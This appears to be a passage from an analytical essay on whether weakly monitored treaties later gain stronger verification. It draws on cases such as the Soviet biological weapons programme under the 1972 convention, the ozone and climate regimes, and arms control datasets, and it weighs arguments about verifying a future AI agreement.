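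Some governments have refused a weak agreement because they feared this danger. By 2011 many countries had joined a convention banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but the United States and other large holders of these weapons had stayed out. They proposed adding a milder protocol to an older treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980, and about fifty states blocked it, largely because they feared it would make the newer ones look legitimate. Their refusal shows that diplomats believe weak rules can become permanent, at least for rules about what states may possess, though it doesn't prove them right. It also left the largest holders under no new limits.

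### Starting small and strict

In a 1998 article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law* (vol. 19), Downs instead proposed starting with the states that will accept a demanding agreement and admitting others later. The same year, he, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that it can be rational for international organisations to begin with far fewer members than they eventually hope to have, as many do. Downs, Kyle Danish and Barsoom again criticised starting with weak commitments and universal membership in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000).

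The approach is attractive partly because a unanimity rule protects whatever arrangement is already in place, so it could preserve strong monitoring as well as weak. If twenty states begin with self-reporting, any one of them can keep inspectors out. If five states begin with inspectors, a sixth has to accept inspections to join, and any one of the six can then stop the others from abolishing them. The rule gives no protection against a member leaving, however.

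Downs thinks starting with a small agreement is the better choice only if it will gain members faster than a large, weak one would gain depth. The environmental agreements he studied mostly fit that pattern. But states that had no part in writing the rules may resent them and stay out. In 1996 he and his colleagues wrote that they did not know whether governments must choose between solving a problem aggressively and including everyone.

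The most serious drawback is that the states left outside may be the ones that matter. In 1996, for example, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, could agree only on modest new limits on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban separately, and they finished within a year. Russia, China, India and Pakistan refused to take part, and the United States never joined. Downs still thought the ban worthwhile, because mines were a terrible problem in many of the African and Asian countries that wanted to sign. The ban eventually attracted more than 160 members, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have now left, citing the threat from Russia, which is not a member.

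The landmine ban is strict about what members may own but much less strict about checking, which relies mainly on their own reports. It therefore supports the idea that a small group can move faster and ask for more, but it is not evidence that the group would also have accepted inspectors.

### Replies to the lock-in argument

Supporters of early agreements can answer that parties can remove a veto. Under the GATT, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced that system in 1995, rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject them. Downs uses this history to show that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement, but it is also an example of a weak arrangement that became strong.

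The move from the GATT to the WTO took nearly fifty years, though, and the method would be hard to copy in arms control. The United States and the European Community joined the WTO and then withdrew from the GATT, which ended their tariff promises to any country that had not joined the WTO too. Few governments could do without access to the two largest markets in the world. Arms control treaties rarely give members a comparable benefit that they would lose by refusing inspectors.

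It is easier to avoid giving every member a veto from the start. Under the Montreal Protocol, if the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every party. Negotiators could write a similar rule for monitoring, although a cautious government might then refuse to sign. They could also let members accept different levels of scrutiny. Bernauer and colleagues cite a model by Michael Gilligan in which the trade-off between deep commitments and wide membership disappears when states no longer have to adopt the same policy. This works better for pollution than for weapons, because a country is very unlikely to open its military bases while its rival's stay closed.

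A demanding treaty can also attract many members if somebody is willing to pay for it. In Bernauer and colleagues' data, treaties that promised help to developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties that offered none. The Montreal Protocol combined targets, monitoring and enforcement with a fund for poorer members, and 164 countries had ratified it by 2006. Money is less likely to persuade a great power that fears for its military secrets.

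The most important reply is that a demanding agreement may not have been possible. Because mistrust is highest at the start, even Downs expects young regimes to begin with statements of principle and other commitments that nobody has much reason to break. He disagrees with supporters of early agreements mostly about what happens next.

When SALT I was signed in 1972, the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory, and it kept refusing until the mid-1980s. If the United States had insisted on inspectors, it would probably have waited about fifteen years for an agreement. The two governments limited the risk of lock-in by giving SALT I's limits on offensive missiles a five-year term. When an agreement expires, a party that prefers weak monitoring can no longer preserve it just by refusing to negotiate. But expiry also ends any right to strong monitoring. New START's inspections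 had stopped before the treaty expired in February 2026, but its expiry ended the parties' right to resume them.

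## The case that the weak period does harm: hidden cheating and unearned good standing

Supporters and critics of early agreements mostly argue about what monitoring will follow. A third position is that cheating sheltered by the agreement, and the trust a violator hasn't earned, may do lasting harm before that monitoring arrives. Inspectors who come ten years later can't erase what the violator learned or restore the time its rivals lost. The main example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded under a treaty that banned it.

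### The programme behind the treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the Soviet programme. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it said it had no biological weapons.

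The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since about 1928. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to expand the programme using genetic engineering, which was then very new. They gave much of the work to Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. Its former deputy director, Ken Alibek, writes in *Biohazard* that it had more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* puts its staff at 50,000.

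Few of these people officially knew what the work was for. About 15 per cent of it was civilian, which provided a cover story. Some employees heard another cover story, that they were working on defences, which the treaty allows. At Vector, the main virus institute, only 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know about the weapons, although one senior scientist thought anybody could have guessed. An inspector who interviewed 100 of Vector's staff at random would have had about an even chance of missing all 30.

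The Soviet programme achieved more in research than in usable weapons. Its scientists developed anthrax and plague bacteria that resisted several antibiotics, but according to the University of Maryland presentation, the stockpile held only older agents with no genetic modification. Aircraft could have spread these older agents from bombs and spray tanks, but Soviet engineers never completed a long-range missile to carry them.

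### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) says the first report did not appear until October, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant.

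The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the state news agency accused the United States of trying to cast doubt on the treaty. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven diplomatic protests, to which Soviet diplomats replied, "You are harming the BWC."

Even experts couldn't tell who was right. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. He doubted the American account, and in 1988 he called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible". He changed his mind only after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, when his team found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. He put the amount released at no more than a gram, which still left open the possibility of defensive research, while American analysts thought it must have been pounds.

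The United States had also damaged its own credibility. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia, and investigators later found the charge unsubstantiated. With no right to inspect, outsiders could hardly tell the true accusation from the doubtful one. The Soviet government meanwhile moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

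### Defectors and an admission

The secret began to come out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Internal Soviet papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the Foreign Ministry had proposed sharing some information with the Americans in January 1990. The ministry backed down after the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having such weapons. In August, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still using talking points that read "We have no biological weapons."

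Western experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. In February 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told President Bush that the American accusations were true. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In April he issued a decree committing Russia to the treaty, and in September Russia signed a statement promising the United States and Britain access to its military sites. Alibek defected that autumn.

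Russia never granted the promised access. Its negotiators insisted on agreeing rules and definitions first, and demanded visits to American military laboratories abroad. Vladimir Putin's government withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive. Zilinskas thinks the closed military institutes probably still hold the engineered strains and the instructions for making them, in which case some of the harm has outlasted the programme by decades.

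### Why the Soviet Union did it

The records of the decision remain secret, so explanations rely heavily on interviews with scientists who had no part in making it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that even a 900-page study could not settle what the weapons were for or who the target was.

Zilinskas, one of those authors, gives a good deal of weight to scientific ambition. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected it. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up and had access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The generals tended to want any technology the Americans might have. Zilinskas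 also lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for the decision, which suggests that the prospect of real inspections might have made it less likely.

The belief that the United States was cheating too is harder to assess. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, but all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed recalled being told in KGB briefings that it continued in secret. Some of them found the briefings crude. Senior intelligence officers probably knew the claim was false, although they may not have told the decision-makers.

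The United States had encouraged the mistake by using double agents, including the Soviet military intelligence officer Dmitri Polyakov, to pass Moscow false reports that it still had a secret offensive programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the deception had been too clever. The deception may have had little effect, since the University of Maryland presentation reports no trace of it in the available Politburo documents, and none of the former insiders interviewed had heard of it.

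Whatever the leaders believed, the treaty gave the United States no good way to prove its innocence. In August 1972 the Americans showed the Soviet health minister around former weapons facilities that they were converting to cancer research, but he complained that the visit was superficial. Weak monitoring therefore protected the cheating party and left the honest one under suspicion, and any official who wanted the programme could exploit that suspicion.

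### What the treaty added to the harm

Much of the harm would probably have happened without the treaty. The Soviet programme was more than forty years old when states signed the treaty, and Soviet leaders had already decided to expand it. The Sverdlovsk plant dated from 1949. The United States had given up its weapons on its own and destroyed its stocks by about the time the treaty was ready, so false confidence in the treaty did not lead it to disarm.

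The treaty may have made it harder for the United States to reverse its decision to give up biological weapons. By 1980 American officials strongly suspected a violation, but the country could not lawfully resume work on the weapons while it remained a party. Any party may withdraw on three months' notice, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* explains, but the United States never did. It had given up the weapons partly because it thought they had little military use, so it probably lost little by going without them.

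The clearest effect was greater secrecy. Because the programme was about to become illegal, the Soviet Union classified it even more highly than its nuclear weapons. That made leaks less likely and left fewer officials in a position to object. Officials misled even President Mikhail Gorbachev about parts of it. Yazov's objection in 1990 also shows how an earlier false declaration can become a reason to go on lying, which a government that had never promised to give up the weapon would not have.

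The treaty may also have had benefits that nobody can measure. Without it, more countries might have built biological weapons openly, and the Soviet Union might have produced more of them. The Soviet case is strong evidence that a state can cheat for many years under a treaty without inspections, but weaker evidence that the other parties would have been safer without the treaty.

### Catching and punishing a violator

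A common reply is that intelligence agencies watch their rivals whether or not there is a treaty, so signing one doesn't make them less vigilant. The Soviet case partly supports this. American intelligence understood the programme very poorly from 1945 until the late 1970s, so the treaty cannot be the original cause of that failure. But this is little reassurance, since the agencies missed most of the programme both before and after 1972. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, credit defectors with exposing it. A government can't plan on getting a defector, and the paper concludes that AI agreements will probably need real verification.

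A better reply is that exposure does more damage to a violator that has signed a treaty. Building biological weapons would not have breached the Geneva Protocol, which bans only their use. The 1972 treaty gave Britain and the United States grounds to protest, and their experts were inside Soviet laboratories eight months after the protest. Such access would have been much harder to demand from a state that had not signed the treaty.

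The Soviet Union suffered few consequences, however. Bush did not mention Pasechnik's revelations when he met Gorbachev in December 1989, because they had other urgent business, including the future of Germany. Britain and the United States kept their protest private, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. Exposure may harm a violator least when relations are improving, because the other side then has the most to lose from a quarrel.

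The prospect of inspectors seems to have had more effect. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying the biological stockpile, because it expected the chemical weapons talks to lead to visits by foreign inspectors. After repeated delays by the military, the Soviet Union dismantled its bomb-filling lines and destroyed the stocks between 1989 and 1991. Advanced research continued, perhaps because it is easier to give inspectors an innocent explanation for a laboratory than for a bomb factory.

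### What membership is worth to a violator

Good standing can help a violator in at least three ways. Membership may give it access to technology, since the agencies that monitor nuclear and chemical agreements also help members with peaceful uses. Iraq, for example, ran a hidden nuclear programme while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Membership can also give a violator a role in the treaty's institutions. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia still is. In 2022 Russia called a meeting under the treaty to accuse the United States of funding weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Finally, a violator can use its membership to deflect accusations, as the Soviet Union did in its replies to the protests over Sverdlovsk.

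The best statistics on unearned standing come from human rights treaties, which usually have weak monitoring and are often joined by repressive governments. Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Of the countries with the most recorded genocide, 47 per cent had ratified the Genocide Convention at the time, compared with 50 per cent of those with no recorded genocide. For the torture convention, both figures were about 40 per cent.

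After controlling for factors such as wealth, war and democracy, Hathaway found that it was fairly common for countries that had ratified a human rights treaty to have worse records than expected. Full democracies were the exception. She suggests that when monitoring is weak, governments earn credit for the position they take rather than for what they do, so ratifying can relieve the pressure to change. But she warns that the pattern could also arise because abusive governments are more inclined to ratify, or because outsiders learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

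Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui came to a similar conclusion in 2005, using data on government repression from 1976 to 1999. They argued that governments often ratified treaties for show, and that repression sometimes got worse afterwards. They also found that links to international campaign groups improved governments' behaviour, and they thought the treaties had helped those groups by making human rights a global standard. Comparing countries that have ratified with those that haven't would miss this long-term benefit.

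The political scientist Beth Simmons replied in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that averages hide the places where treaties work. She found the clearest gains in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where citizens had both a reason to invoke a treaty and some chance of succeeding. She accepted that some governments ratify insincerely, but thought this benefits them only in the short run and while outsiders know little about what they are doing.

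*Rewards for Ratification* (Nielsen and Simmons 2014) later tested whether countries received the supposed rewards of more foreign aid, more trade and investment agreements or more public praise after accepting four major human rights commitments. It found almost no evidence that they did. Donors seem to look at conduct instead. When the US Congress barred aid to severe abusers in 1975, it ordered reports on each country rather than relying on which treaties the country had joined.

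This is a serious problem for the argument from legitimacy, but it may not apply to secret weapons. Foreign governments can often learn about torture from victims and journalists, so they learn little from a signature. They knew far less about Biopreparat, and a signature may count for more when they have little other evidence. Arms control also differs from human rights treaties because a government that complies can fall behind one that cheats.

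### The fear that China would cheat on an AI agreement

The main worry in the AI version of the argument is falling behind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect American courts and agencies to make American companies obey an agreement, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies do not. They think China favours AI arms control for this reason, and because it is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear treaties as precedents. They add that a country that obeys a ban learns less about the banned technology than one that secretly works on it.

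They also think inspection would fail, because the same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. (They note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article.) They would rather the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people, and develop AI as fast as possible.

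How much harm a hidden breach does depends on how long it lasts and how much the honest side gives up while it lasts. Suppose an agreement halves the speed at which each side may advance, and one side secretly continues at full speed. It gains a year's worth of progress for every two years it goes undetected. If intelligence agencies had a 30 per cent chance each year of exposing the breach, it would have about a one in three chance of lasting three years. If they had a 10 per cent chance, it would have a nearly three in four chance. In the biological case, the treaty itself required the United States to give up little, because it had already stopped. American AI companies have not stopped, so an agreement that really slowed them would put much more at risk, and AI also advances much faster.

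It is less clear that only one side would cheat. Some evidence suggests that treaties bind democracies more tightly, including Hathaway's exception for full democracies. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, report that human rights law works best in democracies and in countries with strong civil society groups. But the United States has not always been scrupulous either, as its missile-silo shelters under SALT I showed.

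The claim about China's intentions has weaker support. Dodge and Hochberg cite no source for the prediction, and their evidence about China's record concerns trade agreements, not arms control. The Versailles example is also weak evidence for an argument about hidden cheating, since by their own account the other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to act. None of this shows that China would comply, and a government might reasonably fear cheating by a secretive rival without proof that the rival has planned it.

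Their alternative also has a monitoring problem. They cite Singapore's fraud charges against three men over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. The United States would have to detect this kind of evasion without any right to inspect Chinese data centres. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If that is right, the United States could refuse to negotiate now and end up seeking an agreement later with less to bargain with.

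## How often treaties have gained stronger monitoring

No published study seems to have counted how often treaties with weak monitoring later gained stronger monitoring. The nearest substitutes are a Swedish database of arms control agreements, a set of environmental agreements that George Downs and two colleagues coded in the 1990s, and the histories of the ozone and climate treaties. They reveal a fair amount about when governments accept monitoring, but much less about whether an earlier weak agreement helped bring that about.

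### Verified agreements by decade

Researchers at Uppsala University released the first version of their database in June 2024 and a larger one a year later, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. Much of the analysis comes from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the data. Results produced this quickly call for some caution. For example, two teams studied the same 99 verification mechanisms, but *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) traced them to 31 agreements, while *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) traced them to 33.

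Nearly 40 per cent of the database's 128 agreements provide for no oversight, but this figure does not measure how often weak monitoring becomes permanent. Some agreements did not need inspectors. The database begins in 1817, when Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, and each could count the other's ships without them. The figure also includes the Geneva Protocol, although the Chemical Weapons Convention later introduced inspections for part of what the protocol covers.

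Wan and colleagues found that states concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START, now expired. If each agreement made the next one easier, as a ratchet requires, we would expect steadier growth, or at least no sudden stop. The pattern looks more like the result of a brief political opening around the end of the Cold War, which is how Wan and colleagues explain it.

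However, a count of new agreements can miss improvements to old ones. Although the 2000s produced no new verified agreements, dozens of states accepted wider nuclear inspections during that decade under a protocol that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had approved in 1997. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban also installed many of its sensors in those years.

The word "independent" is also misleading, because Wan and colleagues define verified compliance as checking by an independent body but include the INF Treaty and START I, under which the two sides inspected each other. Chennery and colleagues found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements rely on the parties' own inspectors. In agreements among many states, the parties do the inspecting in 53 per cent of mechanisms, a body that the treaty creates does it in 26 per cent, and an existing organisation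 does it in 21 per cent.

Treaties often rely on existing organisations, which is some evidence for a ratchet across treaties, because an existing inspectorate makes the next agreement cheaper to verify. The treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Southeast Asia (1995) and Africa (1996), for example, both rely on the IAEA. Permanent inspectorates also tend to have wider powers. They make up 21 per cent of all mechanisms but nine of the 13 that involve challenge inspections, which a party can request when it suspects a violation. They also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties.

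These figures describe the monitoring that treaties allow, which states don't always use. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection.

### The verification score

One team at the sprint tried to measure the strength of verification on a single scale. In *Trust but Quantify*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre, it scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

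- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- the depth of access that inspectors get (2.0)
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover (1.5)
- whether the parties or a third party does the inspecting (a lower weight)
- provisions on national technical means (a lower weight)

The weights reflect the team's judgement, and an online tool lets users change them. With the team's own weights, the published scores include these:

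| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992), on unarmed observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971), which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. The team thinks the politics of each negotiation explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapon does. It attributes the highest scores to symmetry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had the incentive and the ability to demand thorough checks from the other. If that is right, a weak agreement between unequal parties may stay weak even after a long time.

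The scale seems less reliable near the bottom. The Antarctic Treaty allows observers to inspect any station on the continent at any time, yet it scores slightly lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Small differences at the top may not mean much either, because different weights could change the order.

The main problem with using these scores to study strengthening is that each treaty has only one published score, which can't show whether its monitoring grew stronger or weaker over time. For example, a single score can't show that inspections under the INF Treaty and New START ended.

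Researchers can use the scores, with care, to compare one treaty with its successor. The INF Treaty, START I and New START score within about five points of one another. SALT I, which had no inspectors, would presumably have scored much lower. On this measure, American and Soviet verification improved in one large step, when inspectors first arrived, and hardly changed in the next 23 years. The Alva Myrdal Centre also has a dataset on how agreements are associated, and combining it with the scores would show whether other families of treaties followed the same course.

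### Downs's environmental agreements

Downs and his colleagues searched a United Nations register of environmental treaties for multilateral agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. They found fifty and read each text for enforcement provisions. Thirty-five had none, or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five used phrases such as "appropriate action" that were too vague to classify. The other ten referred to a specific sanction or sanctioning procedure, fines, or enforcement in domestic courts or agencies.

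They then scored each agreement for depth of cooperation, using published accounts to estimate how far the members' behaviour had changed since the agreement was signed. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, so statistically one score accounts for a little over half of the variation in the other. Most of the agreements had no enforcement at all, so the ten strict ones probably produce much of this correlation.

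Downs expected the correlation because deeper agreements make cheating more tempting. But it could arise in at least three ways. Governments may refuse to make deep commitments until they have enforcement, which is his view. They may begin with real commitments and add enforcement later, as supporters of early agreements would hope. Or some groups of governments may care more about a problem, and so accept both large changes and strict penalties. With only one score per agreement, nobody can tell whether the deep commitments or the enforcement came first.

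Another weakness of the depth score is that it uses behaviour at signing as the baseline, so it counts every later change as an effect of the agreement. That includes changes that new technology would have produced anyway, and Downs himself attributes much of the progress on ozone to new technology.

Downs wrote that he knew of no dataset that followed enforcement within agreements over time, so he relied on examples, including the strengthening of trade rulings under the World Trade Organization. He also cited Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli's research on European integration, which found that governments gave the European Court of Justice more power to monitor and punish violations as they deepened cooperation in the Maastricht Treaty. In both cases enforcement began weak and grew, which counts against the view that weak arrangements rarely improve. But European integration began with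 a few willing states, as Downs recommends.

Of the same fifty agreements, fourteen followed all four of the transformationalist school's design rules, including soft first commitments and no coercion. Seven others started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more states. The median agreement among these seven was 53 per cent deeper than the median soft one, and the difference remained significant after controlling for the number of members. Nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing.

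The seven strict agreements also increased their membership by an average of 308 per cent, so strict enforcement did not keep every newcomer away. But large percentage increases are easier to reach from a small starting membership. An agreement that grows from five members to twenty has grown by 300 per cent, while one that starts with nearly every country can't grow much. An average over seven cases can also depend heavily on one or two of them.

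This is the best available evidence for starting small and strict, and it counts against soft beginnings. But the governments chose which kind of agreement to write, and those that chose strict rules were probably keener from the start. A comparison that controls only for size can't separate that keenness from the effect of the design. The result also gives soft beginnings some support, because more than two thirds of the soft agreements apparently changed behaviour.

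Downs called his data a small first step and advised "a healthy dose of skepticism". His sample was small compared with the roughly 3,600 international environmental agreements estimated by Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute. Enforcement is also different from monitoring, because a treaty can have careful reporting and no penalties, which is roughly what happened with climate change.

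### Ozone and climate

The ozone and climate regimes are useful to compare because both began with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves firm obligations for later.

| Step | What states promised | Reporting and review |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (1985) | "Appropriate" measures to protect the ozone layer | Exchange of information |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Limits on CFCs and halons, another group of chemicals | Annual figures on production and trade |
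| London meeting (1990) | A complete phase-out, and limits on more chemicals | A committee to examine cases of non-compliance |
| Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) | A general aim, for developed countries, of returning emissions to 1990 levels | Regular emissions inventories from developed countries, and much lighter reporting from the rest |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Binding limits for developed countries | Expert review of their reports, and later a committee that could impose penalties |
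| Paris Agreement (2015) | A target that each country sets for itself | Reports every two years from most countries, with expert review but no penalties |

The ozone treaty is the clearer case of monitoring becoming stronger. The Montreal Protocol relied on countries to report on themselves, but it also required the parties to agree on procedures for handling non-compliance. In 1990 they created a committee that could question a country about its figures but could collect information inside the country only if invited. According to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000), the treaty's secretariat also prepared a report on implementation for every meeting of the parties, and the parties could discuss any problems or pass them to a committee.

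The parties added other checks later. The protocol let countries keep using banned chemicals for purposes the parties agreed were essential, which could have become a large loophole. In 1992 the parties set up a process to evaluate each application, and they rejected several. Smuggling was harder to stop. A black market in CFCs grew during the 1990s, and in 1997 the parties agreed that governments must license trade in the chemicals.

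The limits tightened much faster than the monitoring. In 1992 the parties used the protocol's binding two-thirds vote to bring the phase-out of the main CFCs in developed countries forward to 1996, and such changes took effect six months after formal notice. Licensing needed an amendment, adopted in 1997, which bound only the countries that ratified it. By September 1999 only 24 of the protocol's 170 parties had done so, though all of them eventually did.

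Self-reporting still missed a large violation. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production for years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The measurements came from stations that scientists ran independently of the countries' reports. This supports the idea that a community of technical experts can make up for weak formal monitoring, though such experts can do this most easily for a gas that anyone can measure in the open air.

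The climate regime is harder to classify. Under the Kyoto Protocol, expert teams reviewed the reports of developed countries, and a country that exceeded its emission limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. The protocol's compliance committee could also stop a country from trading emission allowances if its inventory was unreliable, as it did with Greece in 2008. But the United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew, and large developing countries such as China and India had no limits.

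The Paris Agreement extended regular reporting and expert review to nearly every country, with allowances for the poorest and for small islands. The first of these reports were due by the end of 2024. But countries choose their own targets and have no legal duty to reach them, and the compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

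Monitoring became broader over three decades while the obligations became softer. As Downs would expect, depth and enforcement both rose under Kyoto and fell under Paris, but reporting kept expanding under both agreements, so his enforcement scores are a poor substitute for data on monitoring. Governments may have accepted wider review because they no longer faced penalties for what reviewers found.

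If Downs is right that the quick arrival of CFC substitutes explains the success on ozone, the framework convention deserves little credit. DeSombre partly agrees, and thinks some of the success was luck, because the main producers of the harmful chemicals were also the main inventors of the replacements. But she also writes that when the negotiations began, no substitute was readily apparent and any replacement was likely to be expensive. On her account, American regulation first pushed the companies to look for one, and they then supported international rules so that foreign competitors would face the same costs.

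*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) provides better evidence of the Montreal Protocol's own effect. It compares research on CFC substitutes with research on molecules that have similar uses but no connection to the ozone layer, and finds that the protocol substantially increased science and innovation on the substitutes. This weakens Downs's explanation, because the agreement itself helped to produce the technology that made deeper cuts possible. However, it is little evidence that the earlier Vienna Convention helped, since the effect comes from the binding limits of 1987.

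Both explanations matter for monitoring. As substitutes got cheaper, countries had less to gain from cheating, so the ozone regime could rely on self-reporting for longer than a treaty on a valuable weapon could. CFCs were also specific manufactured chemicals with a limited range of uses, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of an economy, and cheap alternatives to fossil fuels arrived much later. The two problems differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to the design of the agreements.

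### The data that would answer the question

A better count would have to correct for several selection problems. One is that most datasets include only agreements that states concluded, so they leave out failed negotiations, including those in which a state insisted on inspectors. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* partly addresses this with a dataset of every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, including those that states never signed.

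*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, has a related problem. It uses the Uppsala database to test whether states are more likely to sign a treaty and then fail to ratify it if its verification is demanding. It found no significant relationship, and treaties with more verification mechanisms had a slightly smaller gap between signature and ratification. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants strong monitoring from the start. But governments that strongly objected to inspectors had probably already refused to sign, or had weakened the text before anyone signed.

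The share of treaties that have gained stronger monitoring also depends on their age. If every weakly monitored treaty had a 3 per cent chance each year of gaining stronger monitoring, about 26 per cent would have done so after ten years and 70 per cent after forty. Weak monitoring would therefore look permanent in a sample of young treaties but like a step towards stronger monitoring in a sample of old ones, even though the yearly chance was the same.

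Laurens et al. (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, studied 371 environmental agreements to explain why states adapt some of them repeatedly and others never. They used event history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes over time. They argue that governments are more likely to adapt an agreement when they learn something new about one another or about the environment. Their study covers protocols, amendments and addenda of every kind, but researchers could use the same method to study changes in monitoring alone. Bélanger and Morin, in *Treaty amendment procedures*, catalogued 491 amendment procedures across 691 environmental agreements. Researchers could use their data to test whether unanimity rules delay stronger monitoring.

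A dataset that could answer this question would start with negotiations rather than treaties. It would record whether the parties to each negotiation signed a weak agreement, signed a strong one or refused to sign, and whether they said at the time that they wanted better monitoring later. It would also record the monitoring carried out each year, including completed visits and working sensors. The researchers would have to decide in advance which later treaties counted as successors. To compare weak agreements with refusals made in similar circumstances, they would also need data on relations between the parties and on the available technology.

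Arms control may have too few cases to show whether weak first agreements lead to stronger monitoring. If strong monitoring eventually followed 40 per cent of weak first agreements and 20 per cent of refusals to sign, a researcher would need about 160 negotiations, half of each kind, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The Uppsala database has 128 agreements from two centuries, and many were not weak first agreements. Environmental treaties are numerous enough, but most regulate activities that governments have much less reason to hide.

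## How inspection grew in arms control, and where it was lost

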